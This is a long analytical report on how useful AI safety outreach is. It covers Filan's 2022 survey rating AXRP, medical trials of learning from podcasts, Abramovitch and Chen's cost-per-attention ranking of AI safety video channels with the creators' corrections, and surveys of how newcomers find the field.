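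In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a new non-profit. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under the name Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Murfet, who had by then given up a tenured post, was one of the founders. A month later, Resolution published *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that grant, $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs. SLT is now one of several approaches Resolution is pursuing, so the grant does not measure support for SLT alone. The founders expect SLT to show when in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for.

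Newcomers may not benefit much from the money at first. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship, and its founders acknowledge that this could leave those people with fewer opportunities.

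## Who finds the interviews useful: a 2022 survey and studies from medicine

Nobody has counted how many people an AXRP episode has brought to singular learning theory or any other research agenda. In June and July 2022, Filan asked people how useful they found the show as part of a survey about 24 alignment resources. His *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (2022) is still the best evidence of whom the show helps, although the survey was small and is now more than four years old.

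### How the survey worked

Filan originally wanted to find out how useful AXRP was, then decided to compare secondary resources more widely. Besides AXRP, the list had two other podcasts (from 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute), but not The Inside View. It also had books, newsletters, courses, talks, series of posts and research agendas.

Filan didn't want people to know that he was running the survey, in case it affected what they said about AXRP. The precaution was worth taking, because the field is so small that many respondents probably knew him. He got many other people to promote the survey, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, helped with the design and publicity. *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), an unsigned notice on LessWrong, said only that an "external collaborator" was working with CEA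 to find out how valuable the resources were. Fran posted the same notice on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nothing in it pointed to AXRP, though some respondents may have guessed who was behind the survey.

Respondents selected every resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on and gave each one three ratings from 0 to 4. The first was for usefulness, from 0 ("not at all") through 2 ("moderately") to 4 ("extremely"). The other two were for how likely they were to recommend the resource to a friend who was getting into the field and hadn't read widely, and to someone paid to do alignment research. For these two ratings, each point covered a range of 20 percentage points, from 0 for a chance of up to 20% to 4 for at least 80%.

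The survey collected background information from 139 people but usable ratings from only 99. Filan had made a mistake in the survey software that scrambled the results beyond repair for anyone who pressed the "back" button and changed a rating.

Respondents could tick more than one description of themselves. Of the 139, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career, 51 spent some of their time on technical alignment problems, and 30 had paid jobs in technical alignment research. These counts are rough because some respondents evidently skipped boxes that seemed too obvious to tick. Only 95 ticked the box for having heard of AI alignment, while 109 said they were interested in alignment research.

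### Professionals recommended AXRP to each other

In the table below, "professionals" are the 30 paid researchers and "newcomers" are the 68 people trying to move into the field. The figures are each group's average rating of how likely they were to recommend a resource. Filan listed only the highest averages in each category (and AXRP's), so some of the other figures are upper limits.

| Resource | Professionals to peers | Professionals to newcomers | Newcomers to newcomers |
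|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.7 | 2.8 or lower | 2.6 or lower |
| AXRP | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| AI Alignment Newsletter | 3.0 | 2.8 or lower | 2.6 or lower |
| Rob Miles's videos | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 2.4 or lower | 3.7 | 3.7 |

When professionals recommended resources to each other, AXRP ranked second, behind talking to researchers in person. If we take the middle of each band, a professional who had listened to AXRP had about a 76% chance of recommending it to a colleague and a 48% chance of recommending it to a newcomer. The chance that a newcomer would recommend it to another newcomer was only somewhat higher, at about 58%. Both groups were more likely to recommend an introductory course or Miles to newcomers.

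Filan called this "a bit disappointing", because he had hoped that AXRP would help people get into research directions they hadn't read much about. Those people could include professionals as well as newcomers. For example, an interpretability researcher who wants to know what infra-Bayesianism is for has probably not read much about it, and could be the sort of professional to whom a colleague would recommend AXRP. The survey didn't ask what people used AXRP for, so the show may have been doing part of what Filan wanted.

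Newcomers also liked AXRP more than their recommendations suggest. Those who had listened rated its usefulness 2.6, between "moderately" and "very", and professionals rated it 2.8, a difference that could easily be chance. These newcomers had already found the show and spent at least half an hour on it, whereas the recommendation question was about a friend who hadn't read widely. Many may have got a lot out of the interviews after taking a course, and thought their friend should take the course first.

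Conversations with researchers had a similar pattern. Newcomers rated them 3.1 for usefulness, but neither group put them among its top recommendations for newcomers. One commenter trying to move into alignment suggested that most researchers aren't as good as Miles at interpreting research for others. Filan guessed that conversations are less polished because they're improvised, and that they may be harder to get. Anyone can download AXRP, so access can't explain its low rating, but weaker explanations and less polish could. Murfet, for example, aimed the start of his interview at Filan's level rather than a newcomer's.

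### How few people the ratings came from

Filan also published a "total usefulness" score, which is a resource's average rating multiplied by the number of people who rated it. He didn't list the number of raters, but dividing the total by the average gives it. AXRP's total was 59 and its average was 2.6, so about 23 people rated it. The 80,000 Hours Podcast had the same average but a total of 167, so about 64 people rated it, almost three times as many. Its raters may have been thinking of episodes on other subjects.

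The same division gives the number of AXRP raters in each group:

| Group | People in the group | Rated AXRP | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with usable ratings | 99 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Trying to move into technical alignment | 68 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Spending time on technical alignment problems | 51 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Paid to do technical alignment research | 30 | 8 | 2.8 |

(The last three group sizes include people whose ratings Filan couldn't use, so AXRP probably reached a somewhat larger share of each group than the table implies.)

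The central finding therefore comes from about eight professionals. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 0 on recommending AXRP to newcomers, the average would have gone up by half a point. Still, the gap of 1.4 between the professionals' two average ratings, 3.3 and 1.9, is too large to dismiss. Filan gives standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary between samples, of 0.2 for the 3.3 and 0.4 for the 1.9. Because the same people gave both ratings, the standard error of the gap depends on how closely their two answers were related, but it can't be more than 0.6. The difference between the professionals' 1.9 and the newcomers' 2.4 is no bigger than its standard error, so the survey doesn't show that newcomers thought better of AXRP as an introduction than professionals did.

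Some of the other results came from even fewer people. The resource newcomers recommended most strongly was a machine learning bootcamp, which got a perfect score of 4.0 from the only two who had rated it.

The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. AXRP's total usefulness was 22 among paid researchers but 20 among people who spent time on technical problems. If the second group had included every paid researcher, its total would have been at least 22. Some professionals who rated AXRP must therefore not have ticked the box for working on technical problems, either because they had moved into management or a similar role, or because they thought their job title made it obvious.

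The survey also had selection biases that a larger sample would not have fixed. The people who saw the notice already read LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, or knew somebody who was promoting the survey. AXRP's transcripts also appear on LessWrong, so its listeners were probably easier to reach than the average person interested in alignment. The 30-minute rule excluded anyone who got lost and gave up after ten minutes, which would matter most for newcomers. Filan pointed out in a later review of his post that if a few people used a resource and all found it very useful, you still don't know whether the people who chose not to use it would have liked it.

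AXRP had released around 15 of its 59 interviews by the time of the 2022 survey, and none of those was mainly about law or governance. A newcomer who couldn't follow the interview on finite factored sets might have had no trouble with the later one with Guive Assadi on property rights.

### No follow-up

Filan thought it was "kind of bad" to run a survey that his own show might do well in, and said he would be happy for somebody else, perhaps a grantmaking organisation, to take it over. Nobody seems to have done so, and no later survey appears to compare the same range of alignment resources. In his review, he doubted that the 2022 survey had much effect. The only link he found to it was in Bergal's grant report for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had not relied on it. He thought he had benefited most himself, because the survey helped him work out what to ask people about a resource. His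 favourite question became whether they had learned something from it.

Filan tried a different approach in June 2023, when AXRP gave its listeners a careers survey. It had three required multiple-choice questions and was also meant to show how the podcast could serve them better. He doesn't seem to have published the results. They could have shown whether most listeners were newcomers or already worked in the field. The 2022 survey could not show this because it covers only which of its respondents had listened, not who makes up the audience.

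The Curbsiders, an American podcast about internal medicine, has published a breakdown of its audience. According to *Consume, Contribute, and Create*, an article on digital medical education, 38% were faculty or other doctors who had finished training, 20% were advanced practitioners such as senior nurses, 23% were residents (doctors in specialist training) or fellows, and 15% were students. So even a show that teaches medicine had more qualified listeners than trainees. AXRP's audience could easily be similar, but this is a guess based on a podcast in another field.

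### What trainee doctors say about podcasts

Medicine has better evidence on podcasts than alignment does, because doctors have to keep learning throughout their careers, medical schools often test teaching methods, and podcasts are now a normal part of training. But medical podcasts mostly teach settled knowledge, whereas AXRP's guests often discuss ideas that their colleagues dispute.

Emergency medicine adopted podcasts early. *A Survey of Emergency Medicine Residents' Use of Educational Podcasts* (Riddell, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2017) received replies from 356 of the 605 residents contacted at 12 American training programmes. Almost 89% listened to a podcast about emergency medicine at least once a month, and 48% listened every week. About 72% said podcasts had changed how they treated patients "somewhat" or "very much".

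About 85% of residents thought the ideal episode length was 30 minutes or less, and more than half of those asked had stopped listening to a podcast because it was too long. AXRP's median episode is three and a half times that 30-minute limit. Residents mainly found podcasts through other residents (89%) or on a lecturer's advice (66%), which makes it more significant that alignment professionals recommend AXRP to each other but not to newcomers.

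About 70% of the residents said they listened to learn the core content of their specialty. But the two most popular podcasts were better known for analysing new and controversial research, and shows focused on core content had far fewer listeners. People training for a job may therefore choose a podcast about the latest debates even when they need the basics. Newcomers to alignment who pick AXRP over an introductory course may be doing the same.

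For *Podcasting in primary care* (2025), Rana, Smith and Leese invited every trainee family doctor in Scotland, and the doctors who train them, to answer a survey about podcasts. About 82% of the listeners thought podcasts had improved the care they gave (88% of trainees and 73% of trainers). But only 11% of the people invited took part, and those who like podcasts were presumably more likely to answer. When asked about drawbacks, about a quarter of those who replied mentioned trouble remembering what they had heard.

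These doctors reported their own impressions, as Filan's respondents did. *Impact of a Residency-Run Emergency Medicine Podcast Summary on Learning Retention* (Reilly, White and colleagues, 2026) compared such impressions with test results. Residents at a hospital in Brooklyn attended five hours of teaching a week and got a written summary by email. For eight weeks they had only the summary, and for the next eight they also had a 10-to-20-minute podcast in which one or two hosts discussed the same points. Each week they took a short quiz on the previous week's teaching. The average score was 73.1% without the podcast and 73.7% with it, but 60% of those who listened thought the podcast helped them remember more.

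The study doesn't prove that the listeners were wrong. Reilly and colleagues couldn't tell who had listened to which episode, and eight of the 26 residents who answered the final survey had never listened, so any benefit to the keenest listeners could have been hidden in the average. The study also wasn't randomised, as the same residents had one arrangement after the other. Still, it is a good reason to treat a usefulness rating of 2.6 or 2.8 for AXRP as a measure of satisfaction, which may not match how much people learned.

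### Trials of listening and reading

Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of whether people learn anything from an alignment podcast. Medical researchers have run several small trials of this kind.

In one of the simplest studies, *Why Not a Podcast?* (2020), Roth and colleagues taught 60 residents and fellows about strokes or migraine in pregnancy. They randomly assigned 28 to a podcast and 32 to a written case study with the same learning objectives, each taking 15 to 20 minutes. Average scores rose from 77% beforehand to 93% immediately afterwards, with no real difference between the groups. The podcast group enjoyed the material somewhat more.

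The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each test had only six or seven questions, so a gain of 16 points is about one extra correct answer. With an average of 93%, most people got everything right, and there was little room for one format to beat the other. Roth and colleagues also didn't retest anyone later. Learning from their podcasts is also very different from learning from a two-hour unscripted interview, because they were carefully scripted stories with patients, experts, music and a narrator, and each took 4 to 20 hours to produce.

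Lien, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Comparative Trial of the Knowledge Retention and Usage Conditions*, came closer to how people really listen. They randomly assigned 65 Canadian medical students to podcasts or blog posts on asthma and toxicology, and gave them four weeks to use the material whenever they liked. The podcasts lasted 58 and 37 minutes, and the blog posts, which one of the researchers wrote from the podcasts, were about 1,600 and 1,200 words. An hour of speech usually runs to 8,000 words or more, so the posts condensed the recordings.

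Counting everyone, including those who never opened the material, the podcast group's scores rose by 18 points on asthma and 26 on toxicology, and the blog group's rose by 25 and 33. Lien and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but they had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a real gap of seven. Among the 25 students who finished both topics, blog readers gained 64 points on toxicology and listeners gained 42, which was the only significant difference. The students had already covered asthma in lectures, but toxicology was new to them. Lien and colleagues suggested that reading may be better for an unfamiliar topic but thought this needed more research, which is fair given how few students finished.

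Students also spent only about 25 minutes on each blog post, less than half the length of the asthma podcast, and learned at least as much. But about 79% of the listeners combined the podcasts with another activity, such as driving, exercising or eating, compared with 31% of the readers. An hour of listening on a drive may take less time away from a student's other activities than 25 minutes at a desk. Still, 71% of those who used the asthma podcast wanted it to be shorter.

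*The impact of driving versus undistracted listening on podcast knowledge acquisition* (Jabbari, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) used the recordings most like AXRP, 30-minute podcasts in which two people discussed six medical journal articles. The listeners were 19 residents and 22 undergraduates who were not studying medicine. Everyone heard one podcast while sitting at a desk and another while driving in a simulator, in random order. They answered about 60 multiple-choice questions after each podcast and took a 40-question test a month later. Each question had four options, so guessing would give a score of about 25%.

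| Listeners | Where they listened | Correct straight away | Correct a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | At a desk | 70.9% | 58.1% |
| Residents | Driving | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Undergraduates | At a desk | 55.1% | 36.2% |
| Undergraduates | Driving | 43.9% | 35.5% |

Jabbari and colleagues were too confident in concluding that driving doesn't harm learning. The overall difference between listening conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the undergraduates scored 11 points lower right after listening while driving than right after listening at a desk. By the end of the month, scores were similarly low in both conditions.

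The residents did far better than the undergraduates throughout, partly because they already knew the answers. Jabbari and colleagues gave no test beforehand to show how much this mattered, and they didn't test anyone who hadn't listened. Still, the undergraduates' scores after a month were only about 11 points above guessing. They had listened to a fluent, well-produced discussion of research papers outside their subject and remembered little of it. A newcomer who hears an AXRP episode on an agenda they know nothing about is in much the same position.

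People without specialist training can learn from a podcast designed for them. In Uganda, researchers gave randomly chosen parents of primary school children a podcast on how to judge whether claims about medical treatments are trustworthy. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents* reports that shortly after listening, these parents scored 0.83 standard deviations higher than the comparison group, a large effect for education research. A year later the difference had shrunk to 0.32, about average for attempts to teach critical thinking.

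### What carries over to alignment

The finding about prior knowledge probably carries over best. It matches what the professionals in Filan's survey thought, and it makes sense because a listener who already knows the terms can concentrate on the argument. It also suggests that newcomers would do better to read an introduction to an agenda before listening to an interview about it.

The advantage of blog posts applies only partly to AXRP's transcripts, which are quicker to read than the audio is to hear but still contain the whole conversation. Lien's students read short texts written for them. A 1,500-word summary of each episode would be closer to what the students had, and it would take much less work than a Distill article, particularly now that a language model can write the first draft.

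The trials are least useful for judging what is special to research interviews, because they tested whether people remembered facts, most of which were also in a written source. The case for AXRP is that guests reveal their motives, their doubts and what went wrong, which a test of recall would mostly miss. A better test would include questions about these things, such as how far Murfet trusts the learning coefficients measured in language models, which he explained to Filan but which the paper's abstract leaves out.

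By the calculation Lien and colleagues used, such a trial would need only 58 participants to detect a difference of 10 points. The organisers of an introductory alignment course could randomly give half of them an episode and the other half the paper it covers, then test everyone a month later on both the results and the guest's doubts about them. *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles* sets out a plan for a similar study, in which resident doctors either read journal articles or listen to podcasts that an AI system has made from them. Such podcasts contain only what is in the article, so adding a real interview as a third option would show how much the researcher's own answers contribute.

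## Value for money: the 2025 ranking of AI safety video channels

Donors have to choose which shows to fund before any trial has measured what listeners learn. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, tried to compare AI safety video channels by calculating how much attention each got per dollar. They followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can change the assumptions, and shared their own spreadsheet for the same reason. They started with YouTube because its view counts are public, whereas the results of research or policy work are much harder to count.

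### The formula

The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give viewer-minutes, the total time people spent watching. If a 30-minute video gets 1,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, it has 10,000 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wrote a script to collect view counts and video lengths from YouTube. Based on conversations with creators, he assumed that people watched 33% of each video, but he used creators' own figures when creators provided them.

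The other three terms are judgements. Qa is the quality of the audience, where 1 is a person picked at random from the world. It is higher if viewers are influential, very able or at a turning point in their careers. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but thought an audience of only the US president might deserve a billion.

Qf, for fidelity, rates how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, with the average Rob Miles video set at 1. A video scores 1/4 if you would trade four minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one you most want people to hear. If you most want viewers to take up AI safety careers and care half as much about pausing AI, you would give a video about a pause 0.5.

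Abramovitch then divided by cost. He counted unpaid work at the market rate, because a creator who lives on savings would otherwise look artificially cheap, and he subtracted any revenue from advertising and sponsorship. He estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a total cost of $1 million for Miles, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. With a quality weight of 12, Miles scored about 380 QAVM per dollar.

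### What came out on top

Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted viewing. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with buying attention. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would get 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. YouTube and Super Bowl advertisements would each get about 8, or 24 for the Super Bowl if each American viewer counts three times. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video.

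The best value came from two channels that earn revenue, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse. Abramovitch later called his claim about length "very weak" because the sample was small.

Cognitive Revolution is a long interview podcast, and it did well partly because of how Abramovitch treated revenue. He put its costs over two years at $750,000 and its revenue at $500,000, so he divided its viewer-minutes by only $250,000. Without that subtraction, its score would be a third as high. Another $200,000 of sponsorship would make its score five times higher with no extra viewing. Abramovitch admitted that a show that makes money "somewhat breaks" the formula. Revenue matters to a donor, since such a show may not need a donation, but it is weak evidence of how cheaply long interviews hold people's attention.

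In the comments under Abramovitch and Chen's post, Michael Dickens used their spreadsheet to rank ten channels by views per dollar:

| Channel | Main format | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | Short clips | 217 |
| AI in Context (80,000 Hours) | Produced videos | 36 |
| AI Species | Produced videos | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | Interviews | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | 23 |
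| The AI Risk Network | Podcasts | 8 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 |
| The Inside View | Interviews | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers | 5 |
| Doom Debates | Debates and interviews | 1 |

The ranking doesn't include AXRP. It gives The Inside View seven views per dollar, and Trazzi reported 470,000 lifetime views on his channel that summer, which implies a total cost of about $67,000. That is less than half of what his SB 1047 documentary cost, so the spreadsheet presumably left out the film.

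Dickens also combined views and viewer-minutes per dollar into a single score for each channel. Those scores, scaled to Miles's 32 viewer-minutes per dollar, imply roughly 55 viewer-minutes per dollar for The Inside View. Abramovitch gave the show a quality weight of 0.2, which reduces this to about 11 QAVM per dollar, almost the same as the rate from paying people to watch.

### Trazzi's corrections

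Michaël Trazzi was unhappy with these results, and that Abramovitch and Chen had published them after he offered to help fix the data. He wrote that the 33% watched figure was far too high for podcasts. Viewers watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but an average of 12% of his most viewed podcasts. Any podcast whose viewer-minutes came from the script would therefore have a score nearly three times too high.

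Abramovitch replied that he had started to work out how the share of a video that people watch changes with its length, but stopped once creators began sending him real data. That was reasonable for those creators, but the resulting table mixed measurements with estimates, and the estimates favored long recordings most. Correcting them would strengthen his conclusion that long podcasts are poor value.

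Some of the view counts were wrong too. The spreadsheet listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel. About 12 million came from three videos on autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and Trazzi counted only about one million for the podcast. At the spreadsheet's cost of $500,000, that lowers the podcast from 35 views per dollar to about two. Abramovitch confirmed that he had used the whole channel's views and said the figure had a wide margin of error.

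The correction to Trazzi's own clips, by contrast, raised their figure. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes but received views, so he estimated watch time from the average clip length and published a figure of 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi added up the real watch time by hand and got 4.15 million minutes. They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted the $8,000 for his four funded weeks, while Abramovitch counted 13 weeks at the same rate, or $26,000, to include the earlier weeks of unpaid work. Even at $26,000, the clips got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, about nine times the published figure.

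Miles also found errors. His grants came to about $300,000, not the $1 million used in the ranking, and his channel had 46 million viewer-minutes, not 32 million. He estimated another 97 million from his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, and calculated that the ranking had understated his value for money by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, so part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what to count as a cost.

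Trazzi also complained that some podcasts pay YouTube to promote their videos. He cited recordings with about 20,000 views and 50 likes, 20 to 40 times fewer likes than normal. Abramovitch replied that promotion is a legitimate expense that already appears in a show's costs. That reply holds if the show reports its real watch time, but not if the script estimates it. Suppose a two-hour podcast buys views at three cents each, and each viewer leaves after 15 seconds. The script would count 40 minutes per view, or about 1,300 viewer-minutes per dollar, when the true figure is about 8.

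Neel Nanda, a past guest on both shows, said he would be "pretty shocked" if advertisements reached equally good people. Chen agreed, and thought the question was how much to adjust for the difference.

### The weights

The weights matter even more, because they vary more than the data. Trazzi pointed out that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, yet Abramovitch weighted Miles's own videos 60 times higher. Cognitive Revolution had a weight 12 times higher than The Inside View's, although it rebroadcast Trazzi's interview with Owain Evans. Nanda also found the 0.2 unreasonable, since a niche channel's viewers are probably already interested in AI safety.

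Trazzi proposed 2.7 instead, the product of 6 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 1 for message. At 55 viewer-minutes per dollar, that would raise The Inside View from 11 QAVM to about 150, the bottom of the range for good channels. Neither man has strong evidence for his number. To support his audience score, Trazzi cited the high prices advertisers pay to appear on his videos, and people he had met from MATS and AI safety organisations who said they discovered the field through his podcast.

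Miles's audience weight of 12 came from Abramovitch's habit of asking people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of the roughly 50 people he asked named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Trazzi objected that even if valuable people watch Miles, his typical viewer may not be valuable. He also thought people named Miles first because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber.

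The ranking leaves out Dwarkesh Patel, who conducts long, well-researched interviews. Chen wanted to include him because his audience contains heads of state and company leaders, but Abramovitch thought too few of the episodes were about AI safety, and nobody he polled had named Patel. Patel's show would have been the best test of whether an unusually influential audience can make long interviews good value.

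Abramovitch and Trazzi had already argued about money that summer on Manifund, where Abramovitch questioned whether clips at $2,000 a week were good value and Trazzi answered that cheaper editors with the right mix of skills were hard to find. Abramovitch later assured Trazzi that he had planned the ranking before seeing the clips proposal and hadn't chosen the weights to make him look bad. A ranking so sensitive to one person's weights invites that suspicion even when it's unfounded. Publishing the spreadsheet helps, because anyone can put in different weights.

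### Is watching worth anything?

A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post, lilly, raised a more basic problem. Health economists count years of healthy life, which matter in themselves, but a minute of viewing matters only if it leads to something else. Counting viewer-minutes is more like counting the bed nets a charity has handed out than the malaria cases it has prevented.

The formula also gives every minute the same value. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour, although the hour produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). He thought short videos did poorly simply because of the choice of unit. Abramovitch answered that he would prefer the hour if five or six million people watched it. That is 300 to 360 million minutes, so even he might value a minute of the long video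 at only about 60% of a minute of the short one. In defence of longer videos, he asked when anyone had last taken action because of a one-minute video.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi suggested replacing viewer-minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who take the action a video promotes. His example was a video that the channel Siliconversations made with a campaign group, urging people to email their political representatives. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, at least 2.5 per 100 views. An animated video made with the same group got 1.4 million views and, he believed, led to many fewer emails. Trazzi's measure is much closer to impact than viewer-minutes, but it suits campaigns better than research interviews, which usually don't call for any action. He thought technical podcasts were mainly useful for informing people who already work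 in the field.

Another option is to survey viewers before and after they watch. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, did this for its media work. Its founder, commenting on the ranking, said that about 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk, and that the change lasted. A podcast could survey its listeners in the same way, but changed minds about the risk would be a poor measure for a show like AXRP, whose listeners mostly believe in it already.

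80,000 Hours has since published the most detailed figures for a video programme. Its film about the *AI 2027* scenario cost about $160,000 including staff time. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, or $0.11 per hour. A second film cost $0.39 per hour. On the ranking's measure, the films achieved about 545 and 154 viewer-minutes per dollar before quality weights. Viewers watched 29% of the first film and 35% of the second, so the assumed 33% was about right for videos of this kind.

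High production values don't guarantee such results. Trazzi paid contractors about $13,500 for his video on the hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, and people watched it for 2,600 hours. That is about 12 viewer-minutes per dollar, before counting his own time.

The value of an hour of viewing is still very uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimates that it is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and are probably less engaged. For the first film, the equivalent of an hour's reading therefore costs between $0.33 and $33. The charity considers even $33 cheap compared with its other programmes, but it has not yet found a way to measure whether the videos change what people do.

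### A two-hour interview by the same measure

Suppose a two-hour research interview costs $2,500, somewhat more than the $1,962 the Long-Term Future Fund paid per episode of AXRP, and gets 1,000 views on YouTube. The results depend on how much of it people watch:

| Share watched | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar | Quality weight needed for 150 to 300 QAVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (assumed in the ranking) | 39,600 | 16 | 9 to 19 |
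| 12% (Trazzi's top podcasts) | 14,400 | 6 | 26 to 52 |

If the average viewer watches 12% of the two-hour interview, it gets less attention per dollar than paying people to watch. This is because so few people start it, not because it is long. Each view costs $2.50, whereas a view of the *AI 2027* film cost less than two cents. The average viewer would watch 14 minutes of the interview, compared with only about ten minutes of the film.

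A weight of 26 is more than double the one Abramovitch gave Miles. He gave no other channel more than about 0.5 for fidelity, so an interview with that score and a perfect 1 for message would need an audience weight of 52 to reach 150 QAVM. AXRP might deserve a weight that high, because professionals in the 2022 survey strongly recommended it to each other. If half the viewers were working researchers, and the rest counted 6 each, as Trazzi suggested for technical podcasts, each researcher would have to count as much as 98 average people. If only a tenth were researchers, each would have to count as much as 466.

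Abramovitch and Chen considered using income as a rough guide to audience quality. This would give the average American a weight of about 7, and a weight of 98 would correspond to an income of about $1.2 million. Abramovitch didn't fully trust the measure, since he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. A weight of 98 is not absurd for someone who might solve part of the alignment problem, given that the scale runs up to a billion for the president.

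A more concrete test is whether the interview saves researchers enough time to justify its cost. At an average of 12% watched, people spend 240 hours on the interview, so it costs about $10 per hour watched. If all the viewers are researchers whose time is worth $100 an hour, the interview has to save them six minutes per hour of viewing to cover its cost, for example by showing that a paper isn't worth reading closely. That seems easy to achieve. If researchers account for only a fifth of the viewing, it has to save them about half an hour per hour, which is much less likely. Nobody has measured the time saved or the share of researchers in the audience.

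There is also a reason to give researchers less weight. Matt Brooks, commenting on Abramovitch and Chen's post, argued that many viewers of Cognitive Revolution are already taking action or watch for entertainment, while a TikTok clip may be the only thing about AI safety that someone sees. This is a good objection if the aim is to recruit people, but a weaker one for an interview that helps a researcher understand a neighbouring agenda, because only people already in the field could use such an interview.

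The sum also leaves out the audience outside YouTube. If 500 people listen to the audio and hear half of it, they add 30,000 minutes, which triples the interview's total and lowers its required weight to between 8 and 17. Counting transcript readers would lower it further, and they may be a large part of AXRP's audience. Counting the host's time would raise it if the $2,500 doesn't already cover a week of preparation and editing. Valuing that week at the $2,000 Trazzi charged for clips raises the cost to $4,500 and cuts the YouTube yield to about 3 viewer-minutes per dollar, assuming viewers watch 12% of the interview on average.

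Abramovitch planned to cover podcasts next, then books, articles and eventually training programmes such as MATS. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, had told him that the show got more engagement from audio alone than from YouTube, but Abramovitch found audio data hard to get. No extension to podcasts seems to have appeared by late 2026. In *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, Mox used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a paid three-month programme for 20 new creators, who could choose podcasts as their format.

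## How newcomers come to work on one topic rather than another

Viewing figures, however accurate, don't show what people did after watching. An interview could tell a newcomer that AI safety exists, introduce them to a particular research agenda, or persuade them to work on it. Several organisations have surveyed people about how they first heard of the field or the movements around it. There is less evidence on how people choose an agenda, and almost none on whether an interview changed someone's choice.

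### Hearing of the field

The largest surveys cover effective altruism, which has supplied AI safety with money and recruits. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* had more than 3,500 respondents. About 22.6% had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5% from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post.

In the comments, a reader asked which podcasts had brought people into the movement. Sam Harris, who hosts a popular general-interest show, accounted for 62.6% of the podcasts named in written answers. About 145 people named him, which implies that about 230 named any podcast, or roughly one respondent in 15. Slightly more than half of the people who named Harris counted as highly engaged, although listeners who had lost interest probably wouldn't have filled in the survey.

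Even this figure overstates the influence of podcasts. A staff member of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, commented that an episode in which Harris took its pledge had contributed a lot to a jump in 2020. The organisation had worked hard behind the scenes on that, but a listener would have answered only "podcast".

In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) surveyed 217 people who were doing, or might do, work aimed at the long-term future and had come to the attention of its advisers. Only about 2% of them, four or five people, had first met these ideas through a podcast. That year's general survey of effective altruists, a group further from alignment research, found about 7%, and around 60% of those named Sam Harris.

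Timing explains much of the gap. The typical respondent to Open Phil's survey first encountered the ideas in 2015, at age 20, and an adviser noticed them two to four years later. AXRP launched in December 2020, too late for this survey. Even if it had brought in excellent people from its first episode, they would have taken years to show up in a survey like this.

Another person was involved in 36% of the first contacts, though nobody had introduced more than two respondents. The categories overlap. If a friend only recommended something to read, Open Phil usually credited the reading, because any friend could have recommended it. Someone who starts listening to AXRP because a colleague mentioned it could similarly be counted under "podcast" or "personal contact".

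Surveys of people interested in AI safety itself are smaller, and their results depend heavily on who advertised them. An organiser commenting on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* estimated that half of one survey's respondents came from Rob Miles's audience, so its results describe Miles's viewers as much as newcomers in general. The organiser also recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed. In a 2022 survey of 80,000 Hours users, 61% said 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruism resource, as you would expect from its own users.

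The written results of *EA Survey 2022* mention neither AXRP nor The Inside View. This isn't surprising, since a two-hour interview on infra-Bayesianism is an unlikely way to first hear about AI safety. The Inside View may have done more than AXRP to introduce people to the field. Trazzi has met some who say they found the field through it, and one Manifund commenter arrived as an outsider, but nobody has counted such cases.

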